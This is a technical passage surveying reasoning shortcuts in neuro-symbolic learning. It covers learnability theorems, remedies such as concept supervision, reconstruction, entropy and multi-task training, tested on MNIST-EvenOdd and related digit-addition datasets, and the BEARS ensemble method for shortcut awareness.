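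The calculation for two digits uses both conditions. The classifier misreads exactly one digit with probability $2R_C(1-R_C)$, so the label risk is at least that large. If the label risk is 1%, the concept risk must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The earlier bound of 95% excludes the upper range, so the classifier misreads at most about one digit in 200. XOR is also 1-unambiguous, since changing one bit always changes the parity, but it isn't k-unambiguous, so nothing excludes the upper range, which includes the bit-flipping classifier.

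Multiplication fails the 1-unambiguity condition because 0 × 1 = 0 × 2. If only 1% of the images in the example above showed a 1, about one product in 10,000 would expose the misreading, compared with about one sum in 50.

These theorems assume that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training labels. In practice, training minimises a smooth loss. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound for one such loss, the Semantic Loss. Their version of the loss keeps only the most probable concept combinations for each label, since a sum of ten digits would otherwise require going through $10^{10}$ of them. For example, training might keep (0,2) and (2,0) for the label 2 and drop (1,1) if the classifier gives both images a low probability of being a 1. Keeping more combinations can reduce the training loss, but the bound then requires more examples.

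Their experiments suggest that sums work well in practice. When the rule was a weighted sum with known weights, the digit classifier's accuracy exceeded 98% even with ten digits in each example.

The guarantee is weaker if each position has its own classifier. Suppose the first image is always a 1 and the second is always a 7. The first classifier could read 7 and the second 1, and the sum would still be 8. Wang and colleagues therefore add the assumption that no classifier is wrong on everything, and note that a small set of directly labelled images could establish this. They also need a stronger condition on the rule. In one of their examples, one classifier reads nonzero digits and another reads the operator between them, + or ×. This task doesn't meet the condition because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so a dataset containing only 2s can't distinguish the operators. The condition holds if the digits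 run from 3 to 9 instead.

### A sum as a list of candidates

Wang and colleagues call their setting *multi-instance partial-label learning*, after partial-label learning, an older machine learning problem in which each input comes with a set of candidate labels, only one of which is correct. In a typical case, a news photograph's caption names two people, which gives two candidate labels for each face. A sum of 2 similarly leaves three candidate pairs of digits: (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0).

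The standard guarantees for partial labels require that no wrong candidate always appears with the correct one. For example, if the second name in the captions varies, the learner can find out which name goes with the face. These guarantees don't apply to pairs of digits because K is a fixed rule, so whenever the true pair is (2,0), the pairs (1,1) and (0,2) are also candidates.

The candidates for a single digit $d$, however, vary with its partner. If the partner is 0, the sum is $d$, which leaves the values 0 to $d$ for the digit. If the partner is 9, the sum is $d + 9$, which leaves the values $d$ to 9. Only $d$ is on both lists. With XOR, both values of a bit are possible for each label, so changing the partner doesn't narrow the list. Wang and colleagues remark that k-unambiguity is closely related to the older condition on partial labels.

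### Knowledge complexity and unbounded concept risk

A negative result from the following year seems at first to contradict all this. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, measure how much a rule restricts the concepts. As Marconato and colleagues restate it, the *knowledge complexity* of K is the average number of concept vectors that a training label rules out:

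$$\mathrm{KC}(K; p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*(Y)}\Big[\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \not\models K\}\Big].$$

In the driving rule with a pedestrian and a red light, the label "go" rules out three of the four concept vectors and "stop" rules out one. If 40% of the images have the label "go", the knowledge complexity is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The maximum is 3, one less than the number of concept vectors, and a rule reaches it only if every label leaves exactly one vector possible.

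| Rule | Concept vectors | Knowledge complexity | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 40% "go" | 4 | 1.8 | 3 |
| XOR of two bits | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum of two equally common digits | 100 | 93.3 | 99 |

The theorem is that if a rule's complexity is below its maximum, some concept extractor has zero label risk and a concept risk that grows without limit. All three rules in the table, including addition, have complexities below their maximum.

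The risks in this theorem are average negative log-probabilities, not error rates. Suppose the extractor gives probability δ to the correct vector and 1 − δ to "pedestrian only" on images with only a red light. Both vectors mean "stop", so the label loss is zero for any δ. The concept loss on these images is −ln δ, which rises from 4.6 at δ = 0.01 to 13.8 at δ = 0.000001 and tends to infinity as δ approaches 0. The concept risk is unbounded because the extractor can be arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer, even if not every concept is wrong. If 30% of the images show only a red light, this extractor gets 30% of its concept vectors wrong, however small δ becomes.

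The theorem depends only on whether the knowledge complexity is at its maximum, so it does not distinguish a rule that falls just short from one that falls far short. But in experiments by Yang and colleagues, the *shortcut risk*, which is the concept risk minus the label risk, fell as the complexity of the knowledge base rose. For Abductive Learning, the shortcut risk also depended heavily on the distance function used to select the corrected concepts.

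The theorems don't conflict with Wang and colleagues, because they allow different extractors. The negative result allows any function of the whole input. Such an extractor can read a 3 as a 1 and a 2 as a 4 when the two digits appear together, yet read two 3s correctly, and still get every sum right. A disentangled extractor can't do this. That fits the earlier experiment with all 100 digit pairs, where only unrestricted extractors learned shortcuts.

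### When a constraint problem has one solution

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, instead assume that the classifier gives two images the same reading if and only if they show the same digit. The classifier then already sorts the images into the correct ten groups, and training only has to match each group to its digit. They argue that self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, can help networks form such groups.

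Learning then becomes a puzzle that they call the *derived constraint satisfaction problem*. It has one variable for each group, each variable can take any of the concept values, and each training example adds a constraint. The two-sum dataset gives four variables and two constraints. Different digits must now receive different readings, which reduces the number of solutions from 60 to 36. Adding the two extra sums reduces it to one.

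He and Li prove that a task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. If it has several, more data won't remove the error. The theorem covers Abductive Learning as well as probabilistic methods such as DeepProbLog, because any classifier that minimises either kind of loss also minimises the share of examples on which the concepts contradict the label.

For a learnable task, their sufficient number of examples is

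$$N > \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \frac{|B|}{\varepsilon},$$

where $|B|$ is the number of possible concept combinations and κ is a lower bound on the probability of each. For pairs of equally common digits, $|B|$ = 100 and κ = 0.01, so ε = 0.01 requires about 920 examples. This is also the number of draws after which the chance that any of the 100 pairs is still missing falls below 1%. If one digit made up only 1% of the images, a pair of that digit would have probability 0.0001, and the formula would give about 92,000.

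The dependence on ε is logarithmic here, compared with 1/ε for addition in the theorem by Wang and colleagues. But the two bounds aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues include the examples needed to learn what the digits look like, whereas He and Li assume that the network can already tell them apart. A team that used the figure of 920 to plan a dataset would also have to check the grouping using something other than the sums.

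### Several solutions and a bound on the error

When the constraint problem has several solutions, He and Li count the number $d$ of concept values, out of $L$ in total, on which the solutions disagree. With unlimited data, the average concept error over all optimal classifiers is at most $d/L$.

Adding two digits and keeping only the remainder after division by 9 is a good test of the bound. The digits 0 and 9 both have remainder 0, so a classifier can swap them without changing any label. There are two solutions, $d$ is 2, and the bound is 0.2. If the digits are equally common, the correct classifier has error 0 and the swapped one has error 0.2, for an average of 0.1. The proof assumes that the digits are equally common. If half of all images showed a 0 or a 9, the swapped classifier would misread that half, and the average error would be 0.25, above the bound.

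The next table assumes that every pair of digits occurs in training. The solution counts follow from arithmetic on remainders, and the values of $d$ match those He and Li report for the rules they tested.

| Training label | Solutions | Digits in dispute (d) | Bound d/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder of the sum, divided by 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder of the sum, divided by 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
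| Remainders for both 2 and 3 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Remainders for both 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the sum is divided by 10, the second solution shifts every digit by 5, so 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. The sum of two digits then changes by 10, or by 0 or −10 if one or both digits wrap round, and the remainder stays the same. A task with only two solutions can therefore leave every digit ambiguous, which is why He and Li use $d$ rather than the number of solutions in their bound.

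The last two rows combine tasks. The remainder rule for 3 or for 4 alone leaves all ten digits ambiguous, but only one way of classifying the digits satisfies both rules. He and Li trained networks on these combinations with handwritten digits. When they trained on the rules for 3 and 4 separately, label accuracy exceeded concept accuracy, and combining the rules made the task learnable. Combining the rules for 2 and 3 still left eight digits ambiguous. In other experiments, networks learned the digits from sums and products of numbers with one to four digits, but for rules with high disagreement, the concept error stayed high even as the training set grew.

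In a 2026 extension, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues also define a task as free of shortcuts when the intended mapping is the only valid one. According to Marconato and colleagues, they identify a simpler property that every such task must have: swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. Checking for this property detects the swap of 0 and 9. But a task can have the property and still have a shortcut. Division by 10 has two solutions, one of which is a shortcut, and they differ on all ten digits, so no single swap turns one into the other.

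### Which data each guarantee needs

He and Li also prove that a sufficiently flexible extractor can learn wrong concepts when several concept combinations give the same label, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' result. The positive results differ because they restrict the extractor.

The two positive results rest on different assumptions about the data. Suppose a rule on two bits gives the label 1 only when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0. Both repeated pairs, (0,0) and (1,1), have the label 0, so the rule isn't k-unambiguous. But the pair (1,0) has the label 1, and a classifier that flips the bits would read it as (0,1) and predict 0. If all four pairs occur, the constraint problem therefore has one solution, and He and Li count the task as learnable. Wang and colleagues do not, because their guarantee must also hold for a dataset in which every bit is 1.

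He and Li also object that the condition on repeated concepts assumes repeats are valid inputs, which they often aren't. For instance, no digit may appear twice in a Sudoku row, so a row of nine 5s has no label. Their own theorem covers such rules, but it requires every valid combination to appear with some minimum probability.

Both guarantees can fail on a hand-assembled dataset. A large set of independent draws that produced 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would eventually produce pairs like 5 + 5 too. If the person collecting the data leaves those pairs out, even a shared classifier that sorts the digits perfectly can give them the wrong names.

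## Remedies tested on a restricted set of digit pairs

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues compared remedies for reasoning shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition dataset that uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits, counting both orders of each pair below.

| Even pair | Odd pair | Sum |
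|---|---|---|
| 0 and 6 | 1 and 5 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 and 7 | 10 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 and 9 | 10 |
| 4 and 8 | 3 and 9 | 12 |

### Thirty-six readings that fit every sum

Each row has an even pair and an odd pair with the same sum, so a classifier can exchange the two columns by swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. For example, it reads an image of 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which still add up to 6. This reading, called "the swap" from here on, is the same shift by 5 that preserved remainders after division by 10. Here it preserves the sums themselves, because every training pair has one digit below 5 and one digit of 5 or more.

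The swap is one of many wrong readings. On the even side, the four sums determine everything once α(6) is fixed:

$$\alpha(0) = 6 - \alpha(6), \quad \alpha(4) = 10 - \alpha(6), \quad \alpha(8) = 2 + \alpha(6), \quad \alpha(2) = 8 - \alpha(6).$$

All of these lie between 0 and 9 only if α(6) is between 1 and 6, which gives six readings. The odd side also has six, and the two sides share no digits, so 6 × 6 = 36 readings fit the data and 35 of them are wrong. (Marconato and colleagues print seven readings per side, one too many, since α(8) can only run from 3 to 8.)

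If α(6) has the wrong value, the classifier misreads all five even digits, and the odd digits are likewise either all right or all wrong. A classifier that fits the sums therefore reads ten, five or none of the digits correctly, and 25 of the 36 readings get none right. Some readings also merge digits. For example, a classifier can read 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, read 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and read 4 and 9 as 7. This classifier gets every training sum right using only three of its ten outputs.

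An unrestricted extractor could map each of the 16 training pairs to any pair with the same sum, which allows 63⁸, or about 250 trillion, maps on those pairs alone. Disentanglement through a shared classifier for single digits reduces this to 36, but can't reduce it further because all 36 maps are functions of single digits. Training on pairs of equal digits would rule out the incorrect maps, but MNIST-EvenOdd has no such pairs.

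Adding just one more kind of pair, 0 + 1 = 1, would leave only the correct reading, whereas adding 6 + 1 = 7 instead would leave six readings, including the swap. But the dataset is meant to test what helps when pairs like 0 + 1 are unavailable.

### Annotating some of the digits

The most direct remedy is *concept supervision*, in which people annotate the true concepts on some examples. Training then adds a loss term, $-\log p(C_i = g_i \mid x)$, for each annotated concept $i$. Marconato and colleagues prove that a deterministic map α minimises this term exactly when $\alpha_i(g) = g_i$ on every annotated combination. The map must also preserve the labels.

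How much it removes depends on the extractor. Suppose the extractor is unrestricted, the data are complete, and annotators cover $\nu_y$ of the $n_y$ concept vectors with label $y$. The number of remaining solutions, including the correct one, is

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y - \nu_y}.$$

For three-bit parity, annotating one vector of each parity reduces the number of solutions from 65,536 to 4³ × 4³ = 4,096. Annotating three of each parity still leaves 4 × 4 = 16, because the remaining vector of each parity can be mapped to any of the four vectors with that parity. Only annotating all eight vectors leaves a single solution. Marconato and colleagues note in their short 2023 paper that the annotation needed grows linearly with the number of concept combinations, which doubles with each extra bit.

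A shared classifier needs far less annotation. In MNIST-EvenOdd, α(4) = 4 implies α(6) = 6 and then determines α for all the even digits, and α(9) = 9 does the same for the odd digits. Marconato and colleagues therefore annotated only the 4s and 9s. This is still a lot of work, because half of the training pairs contain one of these digits. If all pairs are equally common, the 6,720 training examples require about 3,360 annotated digits.

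### Reconstruction and the swap

*Reconstruction* needs no annotations. A second network, the decoder, redraws the input image from the predicted concepts, and training penalises differences from the original. Handwriting style also affects the image, so the extractor also outputs style variables for the decoder to use.

This penalises readings that merge digits. If the classifier reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 all as 3, then a decoder that receives a 3 has no way to tell which of the four to draw. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about style, reconstruction is optimal exactly when α sends different true concept vectors to different predicted ones. For an unrestricted extractor and complete data, the count becomes

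$$\prod_y n_y!$$

because each predicted vector can be used only once. Annotations reduce this further, to the product of $(n_y - \nu_y)!$. For three-bit parity, reconstruction alone leaves 576 solutions, and three annotated vectors for each parity now leave only the correct one.

Reconstruction cannot rule out the swap. Under the swap, the model assigns the concept "5" to every image of a 0, so the decoder learns to draw a 0 whenever it receives a "5". For any one-to-one renaming of the concepts, there is a decoder that reverses the renaming before it draws, so the reconstruction loss is the same as with the correct names. The reconstruction term can ensure that the ten digits get ten different names, but not that each digit gets the correct name.

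If the decoder reconstructs each digit from its own concept alone, 2 of the 36 readings remain possible, the correct one and the swap. A decoder that receives both concepts, like the one in the 2023 experiments, allows two more. In one of these, the classifier reads both 3 and 5 as 4, but the decoder can still distinguish them because 5 always appears with 1 in the training data and 3 never does.

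The assumption about style is that the style variables carry no information about which digit the image shows. If they did, the decoder could take the digit's shape from them and redraw the image well even if the concepts had collapsed.

### Entropy, smoothing and contrastive learning

*Entropy maximisation* also discourages merging, by rewarding a classifier for using all its outputs. The loss is

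$$1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} H\big[p_\theta(C_i)\big],$$

where $p_\theta(C_i)$ is the average prediction for concept $i$ over the data and $H$ is its entropy, rescaled so that 1 means every value is equally common. Manhaeve and colleagues used such a term to stop their network from reading every digit as 0.

When the training pairs are equally common, the reading that uses only 3, 5 and 7 has a loss of 0.53, while the correct reading has a loss of 0.02. The swap has the same loss as the correct reading because entropy depends on how often the classifier uses each output, not on the outputs' names. The correct reading's loss isn't zero because some digits occur twice as often as others in these pairs. The problem would be more serious for a rare concept, such as a pedestrian in a road scene, because the loss would push the model to predict pedestrians in half of all images.

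*Smoothing* penalises very confident predictions on individual images. Marconato and colleagues suggest that it might slightly reduce deterministic shortcuts, because these are confident. But smoothing penalises confidence in the correct reading and in the swap equally, and it can conflict with the label loss. Suppose a classifier gives probability 0.9 to the correct reading of each digit and 0.1 to its swapped reading. On an image of 0 and 6, the probability of the sum 6 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The remaining 0.18 goes to the mixed readings 0 + 1 and 5 + 6, which give the wrong sum. A classifier that gave 0.9 to each swapped reading and 0.1 to each correct one would also give the sum 6 a probability of 0.82.

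Marconato and colleagues list *contrastive learning* among the remedies in their 2026 overview. It typically trains a network to represent two altered copies of one image similarly and other images differently. This can help the network keep the digits apart, a property that He and Li assumed in their theorem. Under that assumption, their constraint problem has two solutions for MNIST-EvenOdd, the correct reading and the swap, which label all ten digits differently. So even if the network grouped the images perfectly by digit, the constraints would not determine which digit any group represents.

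### Pseudo-labels abduced from the sum

The overview also covers abductive supervision, the approach behind Abductive Learning. The algorithm uses the nearest concepts that fit the label as a *pseudo-label*, so for a sum of 6 it picks one of seven ordered pairs.

This corrects predictions that contradict the sum, but the corrections can teach the network the wrong digits. Suppose the network reads an image of 0 and 6 as 5 and 2. Changing one digit to make the sum 6 gives either 5 and 1 or 4 and 2, both wrong. Once the network has learned to read 0 as 5 and 6 as 1, the sum is correct, so the algorithm returns the same pair as the pseudo-label. Training on that label makes the network more confident in the misreading.

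Any of the 36 readings can sustain itself in this way. The rule for picking among the candidates can favor some readings, but an algorithm would need outside information about the digits to reliably favor the correct one.

### What happened in training

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction, entropy and concept supervision, separately and together. All models had disentangled extractors. The table gives the F1 score for labels, then for concepts, on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over 10 runs.

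| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept supervision | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction + entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction + concept supervision | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
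| Entropy + concept supervision | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, the models read almost no digit correctly. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits, as in the merged reading above. DeepProbLog's label score of 85.1 is well below the maximum. Some of its models therefore don't strictly meet the definition of a reasoning shortcut, which requires optimal labels, but they read digits no more accurately than those that do.

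Concept supervision on 4s and 9s did almost nothing for DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks, which is surprising because in theory it leaves only the correct reading. The count describes models that minimise every loss at once, and training may not reach such a model. A likely obstacle is the merged reading, in which the classifier reads 4 as 7 and 6 as 3 and still gets the correct sum of 10. If the annotations correct the 4 but 6 is still read as 3, the sum becomes 7 and the label loss rises. The classifier has to change its reading of several digits at the same time before the correction improves the sums.

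How the researchers set the weights may also have contributed. They chose settings first by label performance on validation data, then by the remedy's loss. For Logic Tensor Networks, concept supervision interfered with the original objective and received a weight of only 0.01. An engineer without concept annotations for validation would have to choose similarly and might also give the remedy too little weight.

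Entropy and concept supervision complement each other. Entropy discourages merged readings, which leaves the swap as the main alternative to the correct reading, and annotated 4s and 9s rule out the swap. For DeepProbLog, either remedy alone gives a concept F1 of 0.1, and the two together give 88.0. With entropy alone, the label F1 is 98.1 but almost no digits are correct. The swap would produce this result, though other wrong readings would give similar scores.

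In the run with the best labels, the Logic Tensor Network with reconstruction and entropy read the odd digits correctly and the even digits wrongly. The average of 38.1 therefore doesn't mean that the model was partly accurate on every digit.

### Why the Semantic Loss responds least

The Semantic Loss keeps a label F1 of at least 99.3 under every remedy, but its concept F1 never exceeds 61.5. Marconato and colleagues suggest this is because it predicts the label with a separate neural layer. In their implementation, a small network receives the raw scores for both digits and outputs the sum.

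DeepProbLog predicts the label from the image only through K, so changing one digit changes the probability of the sum. With the Semantic Loss, an extra layer can predict the label without going through K, so it can learn to output 10 for images of 4 and 6 whatever scores they produce. The loss still penalizes predicted digits that contradict the label, but this penalty is one term among several, and the model can predict labels well without reducing it to zero.

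The result for concept supervision alone fits this explanation. The confusion matrix shows that the model learned the 4s and 9s but still misread other digits. Its concept F1 was 21.5, and two correct digits out of ten would give about 20. If K fully determined the labels, a correct 4 would force a correct 6 through 4 + 6 = 10, which would in turn correct other digits. The experiment didn't include a Semantic Loss model without the extra layer, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

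### Extra rules

Another option is to make K stricter, which the literature calls *knowledge editing*. An expert might notice that only 16 pairs occur and add a rule that forbids the rest. This reduces the 36 readings to four, but the swap is still one of them because it turns every permitted pair into another permitted pair. A useful rule has to distinguish 0 and 6 from 5 and 1, and adding more facts about the data doesn't necessarily do that.

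A rule can also be too strict. The rule "both digits are even" would exclude the swap on the even pairs, but it contradicts half of the training data. Marconato and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to remove the unintended concepts without also removing the intended ones, and that an expert may not be available.

### Sums and products together

In *multi-task learning*, one extractor serves several tasks, each with its own prior knowledge and labels, and training minimises the average loss. The counting formula is the same, except that a map must preserve the labels of every task. Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several tasks is therefore equivalent, for deterministic solutions, to training on one task whose rule joins all the tasks' rules with "and".

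Marconato and colleagues tested this on MNIST-AddMul, which has only three kinds of pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Their sums are 1, 2 and 4. Two readings of the digits give these sums: the correct one, and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The products are 0, 0 and 3. To match them, the classifier must read 0 correctly, but it can exchange 1 and 3 and read 2 as anything. The paper counts eight such readings because it gives the 2 four possible values; with all ten digits available, there are 20. Only the correct reading fits both the sums and the products.

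| Training labels | DeepProbLog, concept F1 | Semantic Loss, concept F1 | Logic Tensor Networks, concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Products only | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Sums and products | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The errors mostly match what the algebra predicts. When trained only on products, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks always misread the 2, and three correct digits out of four would give a score of about 75. DeepProbLog read only the 0 correctly. When trained on both tasks together, all three methods solved both, with label F1 scores of at least 98.3.

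The choice of the second task matters. Suppose a model trained on MNIST-EvenOdd also had to predict whether the first digit is smaller than the second. This would rule out the swap, which reverses the order by turning 0 and 6 into 5 and 1. But one wrong reading would remain, with the even digits correct and the odd digits read as follows.

| True digits | Wrong reading | Sum, true and wrong | First digit smaller, true and wrong | Product, true and wrong |
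|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 | 6, 6 | yes, yes | 5, 8 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 and 6 | 10, 10 | yes, yes | 21, 24 |
| 1 and 9 | 2 and 8 | 10, 10 | yes, yes | 9, 16 |
| 3 and 9 | 4 and 8 | 12, 12 | yes, yes | 27, 32 |

The comparison gives only the order of the digits, so the classifier can move them closer together without changing the answer. The product rules this out, because two numbers with sum $s$ and product $p$ are the solutions of $t^2 - st + p = 0$, which determines them up to their order. On a single pair, the classifier could still exchange the two digits, for instance reading 1 as 9 and 9 as 1. But 1 also appears with 5, and reading that 1 as 9 would give a product of 45 instead of 5. Every digit in MNIST-EvenOdd belongs to a connected chain of pairs like this, so only the correct reading satisfies all the sums and products.

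Multi-task learning produced the best concepts of any remedy in the 2023 digit experiments and needed no concept annotations. However, it needs labels for a second task that uses the same concepts, such as predicting the product of the digits, and many applications have no obvious second task.

### Satisfying a rule the easy way

In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, first presented at a conference in 2023, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a remedy for what looks like the same problem. They removed only the labels for the digit 6 from MNIST and replaced them with the rule that an image shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees.

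The rule has the form "if P, then Q", which is true whenever P is false. A network can therefore satisfy it by predicting that the rotated image is not a 9, without predicting a 6. Networks trained with the existing methods did this. With the Semantic Loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the 6s but never recognised one. Its overall accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the rule.

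This route is easy because the push towards predicting a 6 weakens as the network assigns less probability to a 9. If the network gives independent probabilities $p$ to P and $q$ to Q, the rule holds with probability $1 - p(1-q)$, and the gradient with respect to $q$ is $p$.

Li and colleagues write the rule as "not P, or Q" and give each part its own cost $S$, which is zero when that part holds. They then combine the costs with a weight τ:

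$$S_{\text{rule}} = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \big[\, \tau\, S(\text{not } P) + (1 - \tau)\, S(Q) \,\big].$$

Training adjusts τ along with the network, and the weights can differ between images. As long as the weight on Q is above zero, training pushes the network towards reading the image as a 6. For rules joined by "and", the minimum becomes a maximum, so training concentrates on the part the network violates most.

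With this method, the network recognised 97.7% of the 6s and reached 98.8% accuracy. It also transferred well to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 82.1% for a network trained on all labels.

This may not help against reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues object that the method ends up spreading probability over all concepts that satisfy the rule, including those with unintended meanings. "Spreading" may not be the best description, because the minimum over τ normally selects whichever part has the lower loss, but the objection doesn't depend on this. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the rule for the sum 6 would be "0 and 6, or 1 and 5, or 2 and 4", and so on through seven ordered pairs. Whether the method spreads its weight over all seven or settles on one, its loss function doesn't favor the true pair.

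In the experiment with 6s, direct labels taught the network what a 9 looks like, so denying P conflicted with what it had learned from real 9s. MNIST-EvenOdd has no digit labels, so this conflict does not arise. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) accordingly reserves the term "constraint satisfaction shortcuts" for models that satisfy rules trivially, and distinguishes them from models that realise an unintended interpretation. The swap is of the second kind, since it uses every digit and satisfies every sum in full.

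### A comparison from 2025

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) repeated the tests on MNIST-EvenOdd and compared the older remedies with prototypes, which classify an image by its distance from labelled examples. The next table gives their concept F1 scores, converted to the scale used above.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
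| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Concept supervision | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Reconstruction + concept supervision | 1 | 46 | 10 |
| Entropy + concept supervision | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| All three | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

The older remedies give much the same results as in 2023. None works alone, combining entropy with concept supervision works for two of the three methods, and the Semantic Loss again does worse than the others.

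Prototypes matched the best combinations for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and they raised the Semantic Loss model's score from 35 to 98. So the extra label layer doesn't prevent a Semantic Loss model from learning the digits. The prototypes needed one labelled image per digit, ten in all, whereas concept supervision used every 4 and 9 in the training set.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the ten images cover all the digits, while the thousands of annotations cover only two. Andolfi and Giunchiglia partly address this with another baseline, in which they pretrained ordinary classifiers on the same ten images plus more than 150 altered copies, and then trained them on the sums. Concept F1 reached only 39 for Logic Tensor Networks, 42 for the Semantic Loss and 55 for DeepProbLog, and varied widely between runs. Having an example of every digit was therefore not enough, and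 much of the difference came from how the model used the examples during later training.

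## Models that are uncertain about interchangeable concepts

The remedies that reliably produced correct digits all needed extra information, such as annotated images or a second set of labels. Without it, training can't identify the true one among several interchangeable concept vectors, but a model can still spread its probability across them. A model with *shortcut awareness* has high uncertainty about the concepts that the labels don't determine and low uncertainty about the others.

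*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) proposed this goal and a method for reaching it. The paper also requires that labels stay accurate and that the method need no costly concept annotations. In its version of the driving task, which includes green lights, an aware model recognises green lights with confidence but divides its probability between "pedestrian" and "red light" when either is present. The car still stops, and anyone reading the explanation can see that it is unreliable.

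The entropy and smoothing terms from the digit experiments don't achieve this. A classifier can satisfy the entropy term while being certain about every image, and smoothing lowers confidence even on concepts that the labels determine.

### Averaging models that disagree

BEARS relies on the fact that a weighted average of optimal models is also optimal. One of its test datasets, MNIST-Half, is small enough to check by hand because it contains only the digits 0 to 4, in the pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums determine 0 and 1, but the other two leave three possible readings of 2, 3 and 4.

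| True digit | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Equal average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |

Suppose an ensemble has one model for each reading. On an image of 2 and 3, the models predict (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1). All three pairs add up to 5, so the average assigns probability 1 to the correct label and one third to each pair.

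The ensemble has to average the probabilities of whole pairs. If it averaged the probabilities of each digit separately and treated the digits as independent, nine pairs would each get a probability of one ninth. Only three of those pairs add up to 5, so the probability of the correct label would drop to one third.

The paper's main text counts only the digit 0 as unaffected by shortcuts, whereas its appendix counts both 0 and 1. They differ because every reading in the table maps images of 1 to "1", but the second shortcut also maps images of 3 to "1". A predicted 1 may therefore be wrong, unlike a predicted 0, which is always correct.

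### How BEARS trains the ensemble

Ideally, training would pick the optimal model with the highest entropy over predicted concepts given the true ones, but it has no access to the true concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that a large enough ensemble reaches the same maximum, under the two assumptions of the counting theorem (recoverable concepts and one label per concept vector). The ensemble may need as many members as there are deterministic optima, which is impractical for most tasks. BEARS therefore trains a few members in turn and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones. Member $t$ maximises

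$$\log p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x; K) \;+\; \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_{\theta_j}(C \mid x)\Big) \;+\; \gamma_2\, H\big(p_{\theta_t}(C \mid x)\big)$$

over the training set. The first term is the log-probability of the correct label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new member's concept distribution is from the average over all members so far, including itself. The third is the entropy of the new member's own predictions.

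Because the new member contributes 1/t of the average, the KL term can't exceed ln t. For the second member, the term is 0 if its distribution matches the first's, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it puts all its probability on a vector to which the first gives zero probability. Suppose the first member predicts (3,2) for an image of 2 and 3. If the second predicted (2,2), the KL term would be 0.69, but the sum would be wrong and the label term would be very negative. Predicting (4,1) also gives 0.69, and the label term doesn't suffer because the sum is still 5.

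The weights need tuning because if they are too small, all members converge on one shortcut, and if they are too large, the members disagree but predict labels less well. The experiments used 5 members for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. Training time grows in proportion to the number of members.

### What changed in the experiments

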